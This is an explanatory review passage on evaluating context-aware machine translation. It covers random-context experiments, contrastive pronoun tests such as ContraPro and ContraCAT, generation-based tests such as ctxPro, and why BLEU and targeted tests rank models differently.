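The researchers also gave their trained models random context at test time. An ordinary multi-encoder model lost at most 0.5 BLEU, as Li and colleagues' results would suggest. The new model with two previous source sentences fell from 19.1 to 1.2 on news. Appicharla and colleagues took this as a sign that it was sensitive to the choice of context, but a model can depend heavily on an input without getting much useful information from it. A sentence-level model with no context scored 18.3, so the loss of useful context can explain only about one point of the drop. The rest probably occurred because the wrong context corrupted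 the second decoder's representation of the German sentence, which it receives only through the first decoder.

In a more informative preliminary experiment, reported in their appendix, they trained a slightly different version of the model on random context and tested it with real context. It scored 20.9 on news, compared with 20.6 for the version trained on the two real previous sentences and 16.5 for the sentence-level model. The model therefore gained about four points without relevant context during training. Much of that gain probably reflects a weak baseline, since the sentence-level model scored 18.3 with the main experiments' settings.

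Four of the five researchers had disagreed with the noise account in 2023, when Appicharla and colleagues argued that a context encoder that helps with pronouns "might not be generating noise". Their English–German models chose the right pronoun in 46% of cases whether trained on real or random context, and they inferred that even random context had taught the model how sentences relate. A simpler explanation is that neither model used the context to choose pronouns. A sentence-level model in Lupo, Dinarelli and Besacier's *Divide and Rule* (2021) also scored 46% on the same test, although it had different training data.

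Another experiment in the 2023 paper gives a better argument against the pure noise account. When the model trained on real context received a copy of the current sentence as its context, its news score fell from 22.9 to 16.9. The score of the model trained on random context fell further, from 22.7 to 14.1. Random sentences had barely affected either model at test time, but these drops show that both models' output did depend on some of what entered the context encoder. Copying the current sentence barely affected the multi-encoder model in the 2024 paper, which used the other design, so this behaviour may depend on where the context enters.

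Lupo and colleagues replied to the criticism that multi-encoder models are mere regularisers. They argued that few words need context and few context words are useful, so a small data set gives the context encoder little to learn from. To test this, they trained a sentence-level model on large data, froze its parameters, and trained only the context parameters (4.7 million of 65.2 million). Context could not regularise the frozen parameters because they no longer changed. German BLEU rose only from 32.97 to 33.14 with about 200,000 sentence pairs for the context stage, and to 33.16 with 2.29 million, but accuracy on ambiguous pronouns rose from 46% to 58% with the larger set.

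This result fits the regularisation account of BLEU gains quite well, since the usual gain of about a point was missing when the sentence-level parameters could not benefit. The strong baseline could also explain the missing gain. But the result refutes the broader claim that context encoders can only regularise. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) found little use of context in the one multi-encoder model it tested and warns against generalising to others. *Context-Aware Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a model that began to respond to correct context when its training objective encouraged this.

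A model can also ignore its context without having been regularised by it. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with about 7 billion parameters to translate documents in chunks. One model was trained on chunks repeatedly, both alone and with one or two preceding chunks. When the researchers replaced its context with text from another document in another language, its score for translation out of English fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 BLEU, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 for two other models. Yet it scored about 97 BLEU on a sample of its own training examples, so it had almost memorised them. A regulariser should make a model fit its training data less closely.

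## How are targeted tests built, and can they be passed without the mechanism?

Lupo and colleagues argue that context encoders can do more than regularise. Their evidence is a rise in accuracy on ambiguous pronouns, so the argument depends on whether the pronoun test is valid. A high score on a targeted test doesn't prove that a model uses the credited mechanism, even though the test is meant to contain only cases that require it. Models have gained points on items that need no context, or by guessing *es* less often, and some models with high scores still write the wrong pronoun when they translate.

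### Scoring ready-made translations

A translation model assigns a probability to any target sentence, including sentences it would never write itself. Contrastive tests make use of this. Researchers take a correct translation, make copies with one deliberate error each, and compare the probabilities that the model gives them. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, write the usual score of a translation Y with n words, given the input X, as

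score(Y | X) = (1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

A translation's score is the average log-probability the model assigns to each word, given the input and the words of the translation before it. For a context-aware model, the input includes the context. The model's decision counts as correct only if the correct translation scores higher than every altered copy.

The sentence about the bat has three candidates, beginning with *Sie*, *Er* and *Es*. Suppose the rest of the sentence is equally probable after each. A model that gives *Sie* a probability of 0.03, *Er* 0.02 and *Es* 0.01 passes, even though it gives some other opening a much higher probability than any of the three. As Müller and colleagues point out, the result shows only that the correct version is more probable than the altered ones, not that the model would write it.

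Random choice is right a third of the time with three candidates and half the time with two. A model without context can do much better, because the sentence itself often contains clues. Lupo and colleagues' sentence-level model scored 79% on a two-candidate French counterpart of Müller and colleagues' test. A contrastive score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a similar model without context.

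### Making the context necessary

In *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues (2017) removed those clues by design. They wrote 200 English–French pronoun items by hand, in 50 blocks of four. In one block, the English context is "Oh, I hate flies. Look, there's another one!" and the sentence to translate is "Don't worry, I'll kill it for you." The four items differ in the French translation of the context, where the flies become *mouches* (flies, feminine), *moucherons* (gnats, masculine), *araignées* (spiders, feminine) or *papillons* (butterflies, masculine). The spiders and butterflies are deliberate mistranslations, because a French pronoun must agree with the French noun before it even if that noun is wrong.

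The model then chooses between a translation with *la* and one with *le*. A sentence-level model gets the same input and the same two candidates in all four items, so it makes the same choice each time and is right twice. Bawden and colleagues' baseline chose correctly for 80% of the masculine items and 20% of the feminine ones, for an overall accuracy of exactly 50%.

Their multi-encoder models scored between 47% and 50%, although several had improved BLEU scores. This result is uninformative for the models that received only the English context, because that context is also the same within a block and the test cannot detect any benefit from it. Three models with the previous French sentence as an added input scored 47% to 49%, which is more informative. The best model, which had an extra encoder for the previous English sentence and translated both sentences together, reached 72.5%.

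A model that ignores the context can't beat 50% on this set, but one that uses the context may not need to find the antecedent. In the example, the French context also contains *une autre* or *un autre* ("another one"), which shows the gender. A model could match the pronoun to that phrase without connecting it to the insects. Müller and colleagues also objected that small hand-picked sets make it hard to compare systems with confidence, and that every pronoun in this set depends on the sentence immediately before.

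Bawden and colleagues applied the same design to word choice. "It's a little steeper than I was expecting" should be translated into French with *cher* ("expensive") after a question about paying £50, but with *raide* ("sharply sloped") after a question about someone's feet. Their best model scored only 57% on the word-choice items.

*When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) extended contrastive testing to other uses of context in English–Russian subtitles. About 3,000 of its items concern deixis, meaning words that depend on the speakers' situation. For instance, Russian has a formal and an informal "you". Either may suit a sentence on its own, but a translation should not switch between them mid-conversation. Another 2,000 items test lexical cohesion, such as translating a repeated word the same way each time. The remaining 1,000 involve ellipsis, where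 English omits something that Russian needs. In half of these, an auxiliary such as "do" stands in for a verb that the model must recover from one of three earlier sentences.

In *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) ran a large sentence-level model on this set. It scored 49.9% on deixis and 19.8% on the missing verbs, so these items seem to need context. Their best context-aware model scored 95% and 66%.

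### Twelve thousand pronouns from subtitles

Müller and colleagues wanted a much larger test made from natural text, so they extracted one automatically from film and television subtitles. It goes by the name ContraPro. Software matched the words of each English sentence to those of its German translation, analysed the grammar of both and linked pronouns to their antecedents. The researchers kept a sentence pair only if it met four conditions:

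1. The English contains "it", and the German contains *er*, *sie* or *es*.
2. The software matched these two pronouns to each other.
3. It also found an antecedent for both pronouns.
4. The English and German antecedents match each other.

They sampled 4,000 of the remaining pairs for each German pronoun, 12,000 in all. They made two altered copies of each translation by swapping the pronoun and, where necessary, changing possessives such as *seine*, because a model could reject an ungrammatical copy without any context. They also recorded how many sentences back the antecedent was.

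Balancing the pronouns makes a constant guess less accurate. Judging by the frequencies in Müller and colleagues' training data, always choosing *es* among these three pronouns would be right about 70% of the time in ordinary text, but it is right a third of the time on ContraPro.

The filter was weaker for *es*, which often refers to a whole clause or to nothing. The German software did not find antecedents for *es*, so the researchers relied on the English software alone for those 4,000 items. Wicks and Post (2023), in *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, later ran a stricter filter over ContraPro and rejected half of it, including about a quarter of the *er* and *sie* items but more than three quarters of the *es* items. Many of the rejected sentences were like "It was your duty", where "it" has no antecedent. A model can often get such sentences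 right without context, because *er* and *sie* make no sense in them. Wicks and Post do not report how many rejected items were of this kind, and a strict filter also discards some good items.

Müller and colleagues' baseline, an older recurrent model that translated one sentence at a time, defaulted strongly to *es*. It chose correctly in 85% of the *es* items, 31% of the *sie* items and 17% of the *er* items, or 44% overall. Their best context-aware model, which translated two sentences together, reached 87%, 48% and 45%, or 60% overall. Merely guessing *es* less often would have lowered accuracy on the *es* items, but that accuracy rose slightly, so the context-aware model was better at telling the pronouns apart.

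### Does the gain appear where context is needed?

The recorded distances provide a control. If the antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun, a model does not need the previous sentence to find it, so context should help much less. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three context-aware models and their sentence-level baselines.

| Model | Same sentence | 1 back | 2 back | 3 back | More than 3 back |
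|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, recurrent baseline | 57 | 38 | 47 | 52 | 67 |
| Müller and colleagues, best model | 65 | 58 | 55 | 55 | 75 |
| Müller and colleagues, newer baseline | 70 | 38 | 45 | 49 | 65 |
| Müller and colleagues, Voita and colleagues' 2018 design | 75 | 39 | 48 | 54 | 66 |
| Lupo and colleagues, baseline | 83 | 32 | 45 | 49 | 72 |
| Lupo and colleagues, one previous sentence | 81 | 57 | 45 | 49 | 73 |
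| *Number of items* | 2,400 | 7,075 | 1,510 | 573 | 442 |
| *Share of items with "es"* | 36 | 27 | 42 | 48 | 75 |

Müller and colleagues' best model gained 20 points where the antecedent was one sentence back and 8 points where it was in the same sentence. If those 8 points reflect a general improvement that applied equally to all items, they make up half of the overall gain of 16. Better regularisation or extra parameters could produce such an improvement.

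Müller and colleagues suggest instead that the model used chains of pronouns. In one test item, the antecedent is two sentences back: "What's with the door? It won't open. Is it locked?" The model received only "It won't open" as context, which doesn't mention the door. But the German version of that sentence, *Sie geht nicht auf*, already contains *sie*, the right pronoun for the feminine noun *Tür* (door). The same can happen when the antecedent is in the current sentence and the previous one also mentions it. If so, the 8 points do come from the context, but the model may be repeating a pronoun without identifying what it refers to.

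The evidence for this explanation is mixed. A model that receives only the English context can't benefit from such chains, because "it" has no gender. One recurrent model of this kind gained 5 points at one sentence back and nothing at other distances, as the explanation predicts. But the 2018 design by Voita and colleagues also receives only English context, and in Müller and colleagues' experiment it gained 5 points within the sentence and only 1 point where the antecedent was one sentence back. Neither pronoun chains nor finding antecedents in the context easily explains that. Another recurrent model, which had access to the previous German sentence, gained 16 points at one sentence back and none within the sentence. Part of the 8 points was therefore probably a general improvement in that particular model.

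Lupo and colleagues' model also scored 60% overall, but unlike the other model's gain, its gain came almost entirely where the credited mechanism should help. They had first trained its context parameters on sentences cut in two, so that translating the second half often required the first. Its accuracy rose by 24 points where the antecedent was in the one sentence it received as context, and hardly changed anywhere else. When they replaced the context with random sentences, overall accuracy fell to 47.6%, close to the baseline's 46.4%.

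Beyond a distance of one sentence, all three baselines in the table also become more accurate as the antecedent gets further away, even though they see none of the earlier sentences. This improvement comes from the share of items for which *es* is the right answer, which rises from 27% at one sentence back to 75% beyond three.

### Passing with a default and a few cues

A model can also use the context without working out what the pronoun refers to. In *ContraCAT*, Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues (2020) tested a model that read and translated the previous sentence along with the current one. It scored 75% on ContraPro, compared with 46% for a sentence-level model. They then edited the context in ways that should make no difference. Adding "it is true" at the start reduced accuracy to 64%. Adding a possessor to the antecedent, which would turn "the door" into "Maria's door", reduced accuracy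 from 73% to 58% on the items where this was possible, even though "it" cannot refer to Maria.

In a third edit, they replaced the German antecedent with a synonym of a different gender and changed the correct pronoun to match. For example, replacing *der Vorhang* (curtain) with *die Gardine* changes the pronoun from *er* to *sie*. Accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. Some of the synonyms were poor, but in a sample of 100 items, only 4 of the 14 newly wrong answers involved a questionable one. Accuracy stayed above the sentence-level baseline after every edit, so the model was using the context, but irrelevant words could easily disrupt how it did so.

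To find out which step failed, the researchers generated simple items from templates. The model knew the gender of nouns. In items such as "I saw a cat. It was big", with a single possible antecedent, it chose the right pronoun 94% of the time. It did badly when it had to choose between two nouns:

- After "The cat ate the cookie", the sentence "It was hungry" can only be about the cat. The model was right in about 56% of such items, where picking one of the two nouns at random would give 50%.
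- After "The cat ate the apple and the owl drank the water", the sentence "It ate the apple quickly" repeats the clue word for word. Accuracy on items with repeated words was 47%.
- When one candidate was a person, as in "The actress and the cat were hungry. However it was hungrier", the model always chose *es*.

A model may be able to pass much of ContraPro with only the first ability. If the context sentence is short and has one suitable noun, the model only has to match the pronoun to that noun's gender.

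Stojanovski and colleagues raised the ContraPro score to 85% with training data that contained no evidence about antecedents. They collected training examples in which the antecedent of "it" was in neither the current nor the previous sentence. They then added two copies of each example with the other German pronouns, so that *er*, *sie* and *es* were equally frequent and nothing in the input favoured any of them. Further training on the collected examples without the copies added only about 2 points, so most of the gain came from the copies.

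Training that removes a model's default can change its answer without teaching it anything new about the context. Suppose the default favours *es* over *sie* by four to one, and a cue in the context favours *sie* by three to one. The odds of *sie* against *es* are then 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, and the model chooses *es*. If training removes the default, the odds become 3 × 1 = 3, and the model chooses *sie* because of the cue it already had. The cue is still necessary, because on a balanced test a model without any cue gets a third of the items right whatever its default.

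The templates support this reading. Accuracy on the hungry cat sentences did not improve, and accuracy on repeated words rose by only 4 points. The new training also reduced accuracy from 96% to 46% on sentences such as "It came as a surprise", where only *es* is possible. ContraPro was meant to exclude such sentences, so its clear gain did not reflect this drop.

### Choosing the right pronoun and writing it

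In a contrastive test, the model is given a human translation of the context and of everything before the pronoun, which it would have to write itself when translating for a user. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt measured the difference by having their models translate the ContraPro passages and checking whether the expected pronoun appeared.

They compared two English–German systems that had the same design but were trained on different documents. The back-translation system took its multi-sentence training passages only from genuine German texts paired with machine-translated English. The mixed system also took passages from ordinary parallel documents.

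| Accuracy in per cent (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt) | Mixed system | Back-translation system |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive choice, all items | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| Pronoun written, antecedent in same sentence | 74.3 | 73.2 |
| Pronoun written, antecedent in earlier sentence | 47.8 | 70.5 |
| – items with "er" | 20.7 | 58.8 |
| – items with "sie" | 29.9 | 64.7 |
| – items with "es" | 94.3 | 88.8 |
| Pronoun written after the human German text up to that point, earlier antecedent | 72.2 | 71.1 |

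The two systems' contrastive scores are almost equal, but the mixed system wrote the expected pronoun far less often when the antecedent was in an earlier sentence, and it used *es* too often. Both systems were tested on the same items, so they can be compared fairly with each other. Comparing the first and third rows would be unfair because the contrastive scores include the 2,400 easier items with an antecedent in the same sentence.

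For the last row, the researchers supplied the human German translation up to the word before the pronoun. The mixed system rose to 72% and the gap disappeared, so it could continue a good German text correctly but did not produce one by itself. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suspect that parallel documents from the web contain machine translations. If those came from sentence-level systems, their pronouns would often not match their antecedents, and the mixed system may have learned to make the same errors.

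A model may improve on a contrastive test without any training intended to teach it to use context. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt gave whole passages to a model trained only on single sentences. Its ContraPro score rose from 50% to 69%, probably because it treated the passage as one long sentence. Its score on generated pronouns also rose, from 33% to 46%, which is about as good as the mixed system, although Post and Junczys-Dowmunt write that such gains do not carry over to generation. So the model did use the context to some extent.

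### When the candidates are unlike the model's own writing

Contrastive tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Vamvas and Sennrich showed this with two errors that translation systems hardly ever make: replacing a noun with *Ding* ("thing"), and using the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative. If the test predicted behaviour well, the systems would score nearly 100% on both.

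They included small "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's translations instead of human ones. On items made from human translations, these models preferred the version with *Ding* 5% of the time and the one with the wrong genitive 9% of the time. On items made from machine translations, those rates fell to about 1% and 0.4%. The rate also fell for an error that systems do make, dropping the German prefix *un-* and so reversing a word's meaning. The distilled models seemed to prefer this error in 22% of cases with human text and 6% with machine text.

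Vamvas and Sennrich attribute this to how far the candidates are from what the model would write. They measured this distance as the average score gap between the model's own translation and the candidate it preferred. For distilled models, the gap on the *Ding* items was about 2.5 with human text and 0.7 with machine text. When both candidates are improbable, the model's ranking of them is weak evidence of what it will do.

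They did not test pronouns, so the size of this effect on ContraPro is unknown. But ContraPro uses human subtitles, and the template sentences about cats and cookies are probably even less like what most models see in training. Some of the failures Stojanovski and colleagues found may therefore come from the unusual sentences, though this would not explain why ordinary ContraPro items became harder after a small edit.

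As a remedy, Vamvas and Sennrich recommend building the items from machine translations. They translated the English sentences with four commercial systems and kept the translations they could check against the human version. This shrank most of their sets, one of them from 3,404 items to 635. Unusual and difficult cases are also more likely to drop out. They accept that loss because they want to predict typical behaviour. A researcher studying how a model handles unusual text would do better to keep the human translations.

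### Scoring what the model writes

A more direct remedy is to let the model translate and check the result. Wicks and Post built the ctxPro collection for this purpose, pairing English with seven other languages. Besides pronoun gender, it tests formality, missing verbs, the grammatical case of nouns that appear without a verb, and the choice between "it" and "he" or "she" when translating into English. As with ContraPro, software finds the items using hand-written rules, but ctxPro's software also checks that the antecedent's main noun has the right gender and number. A translation counts as correct if the expected word appears anywhere in it.

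Wicks and Post tested DeepL, a commercial translation system, on the collection with and without up to five sentences of context. With context, accuracy rose from 48% to 73% for German pronouns. For missing verbs, it rose from 8% to 40% in German and from 1% to 32% in French. The same system produced both sets of translations, so differences in training cannot explain these gains, as they could in a comparison of two separately trained models. Without context, DeepL wrote neuter pronouns about two thirds of the time, twice as often as it should have. Adding context lowered this to about 40%.

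One reviewer checked 100 English–French pronoun items and found 92 correct, 3 doubtful and 5 wrong. The formality items have a deeper problem. The rules select sentences with "you" without checking whether the context indicates how formal the speakers are, so a model may not have enough information to determine the expected answer.

Checking for one expected word also causes errors that contrastive scoring avoids. If the human translator called the curtain *die Gardine*, the expected pronoun is *sie*. If a system writes *der Vorhang* instead, the test marks the correct pronoun, *er*, as wrong and the incorrect *sie* as right. A system may also avoid the pronoun, or happen to use the expected pronoun to refer to something else. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt therefore trust large differences on such tests but not small ones.

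Exact matching can greatly understate accuracy on longer expressions. On the Russian deixis items, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's best system chose the right version 95% of the time but wrote the expected words only 17% of the time, even when given the earlier Russian sentences. Much of that gap probably comes from acceptable translations with different wording, since the right form of "you" does not determine the rest of the phrase.

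Contrastive tests remain in use partly because they don't require judging alternative wordings. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) report 83% on ContraPro for a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They also converted ctxPro into a contrastive test by replacing the expected word with others from the same category, but they acknowledge that a replacement may not fit the sentence grammatically. A model can reject a replacement that doesn't fit without using the context. Müller and colleagues had tried to prevent this problem by changing the possessives.

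## Why do targeted tests and aggregate scores disagree?

A context-aware model can do far better than its baseline on a targeted test while its BLEU score stays the same or even falls. This is largely because few sentences in an ordinary test set need the added input, so even a large improvement on them adds little to the average. A side effect that slightly improves every sentence, however, raises the average by the full amount of that improvement.

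### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose that people mark each translated sentence as right or wrong, and the aggregate score is the percentage they mark right. Let p be the share of sentences that need the added input. Then

total gain = p × (gain on sentences that need the input) + (1 − p) × (gain on the rest)

Suppose 2% of the sentences in a test set need context. Model A has learned to resolve pronouns, so it gains 30 points on those sentences and nothing on the rest, for a total gain of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. Model B ignores the context, but better regularisation improves it by 1 point on every kind of sentence, so its total gain is 1.0. A researcher who looks only at the aggregate score will prefer model B, and may also credit its gain to pronoun resolution. On a targeted test, where every sentence needs context, model A gains 30 points and model B gains 1. The two models would tie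 if 3.3% of the sentences needed context.

The formula above is only a rough guide to BLEU, which pools matching words and phrases across the whole test set instead of averaging sentence scores. BLEU combines the match rates for phrases of one to four words and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. A corrected pronoun also counts for less in BLEU, because it changes only one word even though it may make the whole sentence right. In 1,000 sentences of 20 words each, model A would correct six pronouns. For a system that scores about 30 BLEU, those corrections would add at most about 0.1 points, even if all the words around the pronouns already matched the reference.

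An extra input can also raise BLEU by making translations longer, because BLEU penalises output that is too short. Huo and colleagues translated product descriptions from English into Chinese and added a vector that summarised the product's title. BLEU rose from 33.7 to 34.5 with this vector, and to 34.7 with a vector of random numbers instead. The baseline's translations had been about 7% too short, and either vector made them slightly longer. Under the usual penalty formula, the change in length accounts for about half of the gain from random numbers.

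Sampling error makes a small gain on context-dependent sentences even harder to see. In a test set of 3,000 sentences, 60 would need context, and model A would get 18 more of them right. But the models would also differ on the other 2,940 sentences, for reasons unrelated to context. Suppose a fifth of those switch between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely. The net effect of these 588 changes averages zero, but its standard deviation is √588, or about 24 sentences, which is larger than the gain of 18. The test set would need about 22,000 sentences for the expected gain to be twice the standard deviation, and even then differences between training runs would remain. The gain would be quite easy to detect if only the 60 relevant sentences were scored, because random changes there would have a standard deviation below 8.

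*English-Czech Systems in WMT19* (2019) reports a document-level system that beat the previous year's sentence-level system by 0.1 BLEU, which was not statistically significant. When the same system translated single sentences, it scored 0.6 BLEU lower, a significant loss. The system worked better on longer inputs, but the first comparison alone would have suggested that context made no difference.

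### How common are words that need context?

Researchers had mostly chosen in advance which words to test. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, in *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), instead looked for the words that context helped most. They translated TED talks from English into 14 languages with models that could work with or without the preceding translated sentences. For each word of the human translation, they computed

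context usage = log (probability with context ÷ probability without context)

For German, the average over all words was 0.005, which means a word became about 0.5% more probable if the logarithms are natural. For second-person pronouns, where the translator must choose between formal and informal address, the average was 0.222, or about 25% more probable. For nouns, it was slightly negative.

The researchers then read the words with the highest values and found five recurring kinds: pronouns, formality, verb forms, repeated terms that need a consistent translation, and words that English omits. They wrote software to tag all five. It tagged only 4.5% of the English sentences as omitting a word, and even that figure is uncertain, because native speakers who checked these tags in eight languages accepted between 26% and 78% of them. They accepted nearly all the tags for the other four kinds.

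Mohammed and Niculae ran the same software on a German test set of TED talks for *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*. It tagged 180 pronouns among 40,877 tokens (words and punctuation marks), or 0.4%. Repeated terms made up 1.4% and words that mark formality 1.5%. In the French talks, pronouns made up 1.2% and verb forms 3.1%. The tagged words may need context, but a sentence-level model already translates many of them correctly, so context can improve the translation of an even smaller share.

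### When the two scores rank models differently

Müller and colleagues measured both kinds of score on the same models. Their best model gained 16 points of accuracy on ContraPro, their pronoun test, but only 1.2 and 0.4 BLEU on two sets of news articles. The table compares it with three other context-aware models. The table's BLEU scores ignore capitalization because the researchers scored the newer models only that way, which changes some gains by 0.1 or 0.2.

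| Gain over the sentence-level baseline (Müller and colleagues) | Pronoun accuracy, points | BLEU, 2017 news | BLEU, 2018 news | BLEU, ContraPro sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | +16 | +1.1 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Two sentences joined, no extra encoder | +9 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Separate encoders for the previous English and German sentences | +8 | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Voita and colleagues' 2018 design | +2 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +0.6 |

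The best model and the 2018 design had similar average gains on news, 0.8 and 0.9 BLEU, but the best model gained 16 points on pronouns and the 2018 design gained 2. The last column also shows that rarity is only part of the explanation. Every ContraPro sentence contains a pronoun under test, but the best model's BLEU gain there was no larger than on news. BLEU counts every word in a sentence, and most of those words are not pronouns.

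*Document-level Neural MT* (Lopes, Farajian and colleagues, 2020) reports a more extreme case. Its strong baselines were trained on about 20 million sentence pairs per language and then on TED talks, and its results average three training runs. No context-aware model beat the German or French baseline by more than 0.1 BLEU. One German model, which translated the previous sentence along with the current one, scored 30.9 BLEU against the baseline's 32.1, but its accuracy on ContraPro was 70.8% against the baseline's 45.0%. Another model, which stored its internal states from earlier sentences in a memory, matched the baseline's BLEU score and reached 45.2% on ContraPro. It would therefore rank above the first model on BLEU, despite almost no improvement on pronouns.

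Better pronoun translation can't have lowered BLEU by 1.2 points, so the first model must have become worse at something else, perhaps because its inputs were twice as long. The aggregate score was useful here because it reflected a decline that the pronoun test could not detect.

Huo and colleagues' results are more mixed. They compared a sentence-level model with one that translated two sentences together, on ordinary test sets and on sets rich in pronouns. They measured BLEU and how often each model's pronouns matched those in the reference translation.

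| Gain from translating two sentences together (Huo and colleagues) | BLEU | Pronouns matching the reference, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subtitles | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| ContraPro | +2.6 | +14.1 |
| Ordinary news | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| News sentences that refer back to the previous one | +0.8 | +2.1 |

Selecting news sentences that refer back to the previous one made little difference to the BLEU gain, but for subtitles the gain nearly tripled on ContraPro. BLEU can evidently reflect better pronoun translation when there are enough pronouns and the sentences are short. ContraPro's sentences average 11 words, compared with 26 in the selected news.

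When the model chose between ready-made translations, its accuracy on ContraPro rose from 48.7% to 82.6%. A model that received only the previous English sentence reached 64.3%. Both models scored 33.1 BLEU on the same sentences, despite the 18-point difference in accuracy. When they wrote their own translations, their pronouns matched the reference almost equally often, 49.5% and 47.4% of the time. In the multiple-choice test, the stronger model also had the human translation of the previous sentence. Most of the 18 points may therefore make no difference when the models are used to translate, which would make the equal BLEU scores less misleading than the ContraPro results suggest.

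### Is rarity always the explanation?

Mohammed and Niculae also found that models looked alike on one data set and different on another. They scored pronouns with F1, which combines the share of the reference's tagged pronouns that a model produces with the share of the model's own pronouns that are right. The "joined sentences" model in the table received the current sentence and up to five earlier ones as a single input.

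| German pronoun F1 (Mohammed and Niculae) | TED talks | ContraPro |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level model | 62 | 39 |
| Joined sentences | 60 | 48 |
| Separate context encoders | 61 | 40 |
| Sentence-level model, given context it was not trained on | 38 | 45 |

The paper attributes the similar scores of the first three models on the talks to the low share of tagged pronouns, 0.4% compared with 2.4% in ContraPro. That explanation is incomplete, because F1 is computed only from tagged pronouns, so other words can't dilute it as they dilute BLEU. The small number of pronouns does make F1 less precise. With 180 pronouns, the standard error is roughly 4 points, so the differences of 1 or 2 points on the talks are too small to distinguish from chance. But a gain of 9 points, as on ContraPro, would probably have been visible.

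The pronouns in the talks may have been easier. A default guess of *es* works better in ordinary text than on ContraPro's balanced pronouns, which would explain why the sentence-level model scored 62 on the talks and 39 on ContraPro.

The last row of the table shows that a developer who relied on targeted tests alone could prefer a setup that can barely translate a talk. When Mohammed and Niculae gave the sentence-level model context that it had not learned to handle, its BLEU score on the talks fell from 23.2 to 3.5. Yet both of its pronoun scores on ContraPro rose, F1 from 39 to 45 and accuracy at choosing between ready-made translations from 42% to 47%.

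Aggregate scores can also disagree with each other. For the smaller models in *When Does Translation Require Context?*, BLEU was highest for most languages when the model received human translations of the earlier sentences. COMET, which is trained on human judgements, was higher for the models without context. On the tagged words, context often produced significant gains for omitted words and formality, but not for repeated terms or verb forms.

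### Do rare errors matter?

Kim and colleagues warned that a large gain on a targeted test may not carry over to ordinary text, where few errors depend on context. They accepted that BLEU and TER might miss some improvements, but argued that if neither score clearly rises, there must be very few improvements. Their own readers had found hardly any from coreference.

Lopes and colleagues' results support this warning. Their German model gained 25.8 points on ContraPro, almost entirely on *er* and *sie*, which make up two thirds of the test. If we weight the accuracies by how common the three pronouns are in Müller and colleagues' training data, where *es* dominates, the baseline gets 71% right and the context-aware model 82%, a gain of only about 11.5 points. Ordinary text also contains many sentences without any of these pronouns, and there the model's loss of general quality is not offset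 by better pronoun translation. Even Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, who want the field to move to whole documents, acknowledge that the commercial success of sentence-level translation suggests these errors may not justify more complicated systems.

Müller and colleagues, including Voita, had already argued that measures of overall quality are poorly suited to detecting what context contributes. A wrong pronoun lowers BLEU very little, even if it makes a technician shut off the valve instead of the pump. An error that is rare among sentences can also be common among documents. If 2% of sentences contain one, independently of each other, then about 53% (1 − 0.98³⁷) of 37-sentence documents contain at least one. The news documents in Kim and colleagues' training data average 37 sentences.

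The best evidence that readers notice such errors comes from *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018). Läubli and colleagues retested the claim of parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), which meant that the quality scores of human and machine translations showed no statistically significant difference. Professional translators compared the two kinds of translation, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

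When the raters judged how well single sentences conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, they preferred the human translation in 86 of the 189 comparisons that did not end in a tie. The difference was not significant. For whole articles, they preferred the human translation in 104 of 178, which was significant. They also preferred the human translation when they judged only the quality of the English, more strongly for articles than for sentences.

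One article was about a new app, which the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". In the machine translation, the name appeared as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice the name changing.

However, Läubli and colleagues compared a machine with human translators, not a sentence-level model with a context-aware one. Human translations may be better in ways that no context encoder would provide. The raters also agreed only weakly, with scores between 0.13 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study supports judging whole documents, but it doesn't show how much a 16-point gain on pronouns matters to readers.

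Lopes and colleagues came closer to testing that. Professional annotators marked errors in translated chat conversations, and a critical error counted ten times as much as a minor one. For Portuguese, a model that summarised each earlier sentence in a single vector scored 95.2 against the baseline's 92.5, although its BLEU score was only 0.5 higher. For French, the same model had the highest BLEU score of the three systems compared but the lowest human score. These results come from only about 200 sentences per system and language, mostly from conversations in which the output differed most from the baseline's. The evaluation also left out the model that had gained so much on German pronouns, so it is still unclear whether readers would have accepted its lower general quality in exchange for those gains.

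Part of the dispute arises because the two scores measure different things. BLEU on a general test set estimates whether ordinary translations have moved closer to human ones overall, which matters to a company choosing a system for everyday text. For a researcher trying to improve how well a model tells the right pronoun from the wrong ones, ContraPro estimates that ability directly. Neither score shows how much of a BLEU gain came from pronouns. To estimate that, researchers need to score the context-dependent words in the general test set separately from the other words, using the same measure for both.

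*When Does Translation Require Context?* offers a partial comparison. For its larger models, which were first trained on large collections of single sentences, context improved the aggregate scores, especially COMET. The gains on the tagged words were less pronounced. These gains are not strictly comparable because COMET and the word scores use different scales. Still, if context had helped mainly by resolving these ambiguities, scores on the tagged words should have improved the most.

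## Which experiments can tie a gain to the added input?

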